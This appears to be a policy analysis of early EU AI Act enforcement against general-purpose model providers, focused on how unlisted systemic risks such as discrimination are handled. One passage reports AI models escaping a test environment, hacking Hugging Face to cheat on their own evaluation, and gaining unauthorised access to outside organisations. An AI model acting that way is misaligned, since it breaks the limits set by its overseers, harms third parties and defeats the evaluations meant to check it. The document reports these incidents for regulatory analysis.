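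California law also influences these documents. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply. A company that writes one document for both SB 53 and the EU AI Act has a reason to organise it around the dangers both laws cover, which are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Discrimination and concentration of power are in the Code's appendix but have no obvious place in a law about catastrophes.

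METR's framework, offered only as an illustration, changed in a similar way. The August 2025 version gave critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, economic security and concentration of power as examples of risks for a developer to review. In November METR added California's law to its sources and removed those examples. In the newer version, the fictional developer still has to review risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and to select further risks that meet certain criteria. A developer that copied it would have a procedure for unlisted risks but no examples of what they might be.

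Developers publish results on some social harms in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These can include tests for bias, false answers and flattery of the user. But a bias score is only part of what the Code requires for a systemic risk, so a company could test thoroughly for discrimination without treating it as a systemic risk.

A provider may have analysed discrimination in detail in its unpublished Model Report before ruling it out as a systemic risk. But if a company had accepted such a risk as systemic, its public framework would probably mention it, because the company would have had to write criteria and plan evaluations for it.

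### The AI Office's powers and resources

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The Commission describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. The talks are private, and any discussion of unlisted risks has probably taken place in them.

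The first formal power is to request information under Article 91 of the Act. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second, and the company then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Wrong, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This gives the AI Office some leverage over providers on unlisted risks, even though those risks are not clearly defined. A provider may argue that concentration of power is not a systemic risk, but it can be fined if it falsely claims to have analysed the question.

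According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the information gathered is insufficient or if the scientific panel has issued a "qualified alert" about systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider before using its strongest powers, ordering mitigation or a recall under Article 93. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

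In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had interfered with outside systems, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that models their makers had failed to control could be recalled "in extreme cases". The Commission has not suggested a recall for a harm that depends on millions of ordinary conversations, and one would be hard to justify.

The scientific panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting by August. The European Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. His work includes model testing and evaluation. The panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level. That wording fits a model that finds software vulnerabilities better than one that might be making people lonelier. The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts.

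ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit with cybersecurity and by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has worked with the AI Office on a different task, contributing to a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some organisations must carry out before using high-risk AI systems (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

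Those organisations must use the template from December 2027. It may help a public body notice that a screening tool treats applicants unfairly, but each organisation assesses only its own use, so the template won't help anyone see that the same bias recurs in tools across the market. No agency seems to do for social harms in the models themselves what ENISA does for cyber offence.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics inside the EU have also complained about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

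### Who can complain?

The AI Office launched three reporting tools in August 2026. The broadest is the Complaint Tool, which any person or company can use, but only to report providers of AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. A ChatGPT user could complain about ChatGPT as a product. A rejected job applicant usually could not use the tool to complain about CV-screening software, because a national authority will normally supervise the software's maker.

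By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Companies that build on a general-purpose model might report bias through the channel meant for them, but they depend on the model's provider and may not want to quarrel with it.

The Whistleblower Tool may be the most useful of the three for unlisted risks. It lets people who work with providers of systems or models report confidentially to the AI Office. An employee would know if a risk team had dropped discrimination from its list without any analysis, which hardly anyone outside the company and the AI Office could find out.

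The AI Office has not published figures on complaints, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone has used these tools to report a structural harm.

### The first requests for information

Reports disagree about when the AI Office sent its first formal requests, but the best-supported date is 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, gives that date. Euractiv supports it, reporting on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said the Commission used its new powers for the first time that week. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) starts its account on 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

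The Commission's questions had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. It sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, mostly ones that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal queries. It sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name these developers, and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with those providers.

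She described the Commission's safety questions in some detail. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect their physical infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Nothing in the published accounts concerns fundamental rights, discrimination or effects on society. The question about monitoring after release comes closest, because most structural harms arise from the use of models, but Virkkunen presented it as a safety matter. The AI Office has not published the additional questions on Article 55 that Mätzler mentions, and they may have covered how providers choose which risks to assess.

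A second round followed in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems attacked outside organisations. In one case, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

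This time the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. All of these questions fall under cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks the Code specifies.

With so few evaluators, the AI Office is right to deal with models that have hacked four organisations before it turns to loneliness. As a result, though, its early experience, and any precedents it sets, will come from incidents with a known date, an identifiable victim and technical logs.

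The Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The investigations would face a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

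A decision on whether a careless assessment breaks Article 55 by itself would also matter for unlisted risks, because the article requires providers to assess them. If the Commission won, it could use the precedent against a provider that had ignored discrimination, though it would still have to show that discrimination was a possible systemic risk. If it lost, companies would have more room to treat the early stages of their work as research.

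### No public decision on an unlisted risk

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine under the rules for general-purpose models, and there was no public record of a designation based on a model's reach. It also does not appear to have issued guidance on unlisted risks or announced plans to revise the Code's list.

When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named the Code's four systemic risks among those that providers must address, and added "threats to fundamental rights". The addition hints that the Commission does not regard the Code's list as closed, but it is a phrase in an announcement and has no criteria attached.

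In October the Commission published a study of the Code's Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk. The study interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose. It also applies *effet utile*, the EU principle of reading a rule so that it has practical effect, and ends with a checklist for companies. The Commission could order a similar study on how signatories identify unlisted risks, where the Code is at least as unclear. *Effet utile* might help there, since a duty to consider other risks achieves little if every provider can dismiss them in a sentence.

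The Advisory Forum, which can only advise the Commission on the Act, may take up AI companions, one of the test cases. Members discussed them as a possible topic for future advice at a meeting on 16 November. They also elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs. She is likely to raise the decision to make discrimination optional, since CDT was its fiercest critic.

Other campaigners want tougher enforcement but have different priorities. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, called on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, also want the EU to verify what companies declare about themselves. That could help with unlisted risks, because a provider's decision to reject one is also self-declared. But the letter's examples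 of what to verify are computing power and evaluation results, and the reasons it gives for urgency are cyberattacks and loss of control.

Four months of enforcement is too short a time to show how the AI Office will treat harms to society. Under the comparable Digital Services Act, duties for the first very large platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission took more than two years to issue its first fine and its preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design.
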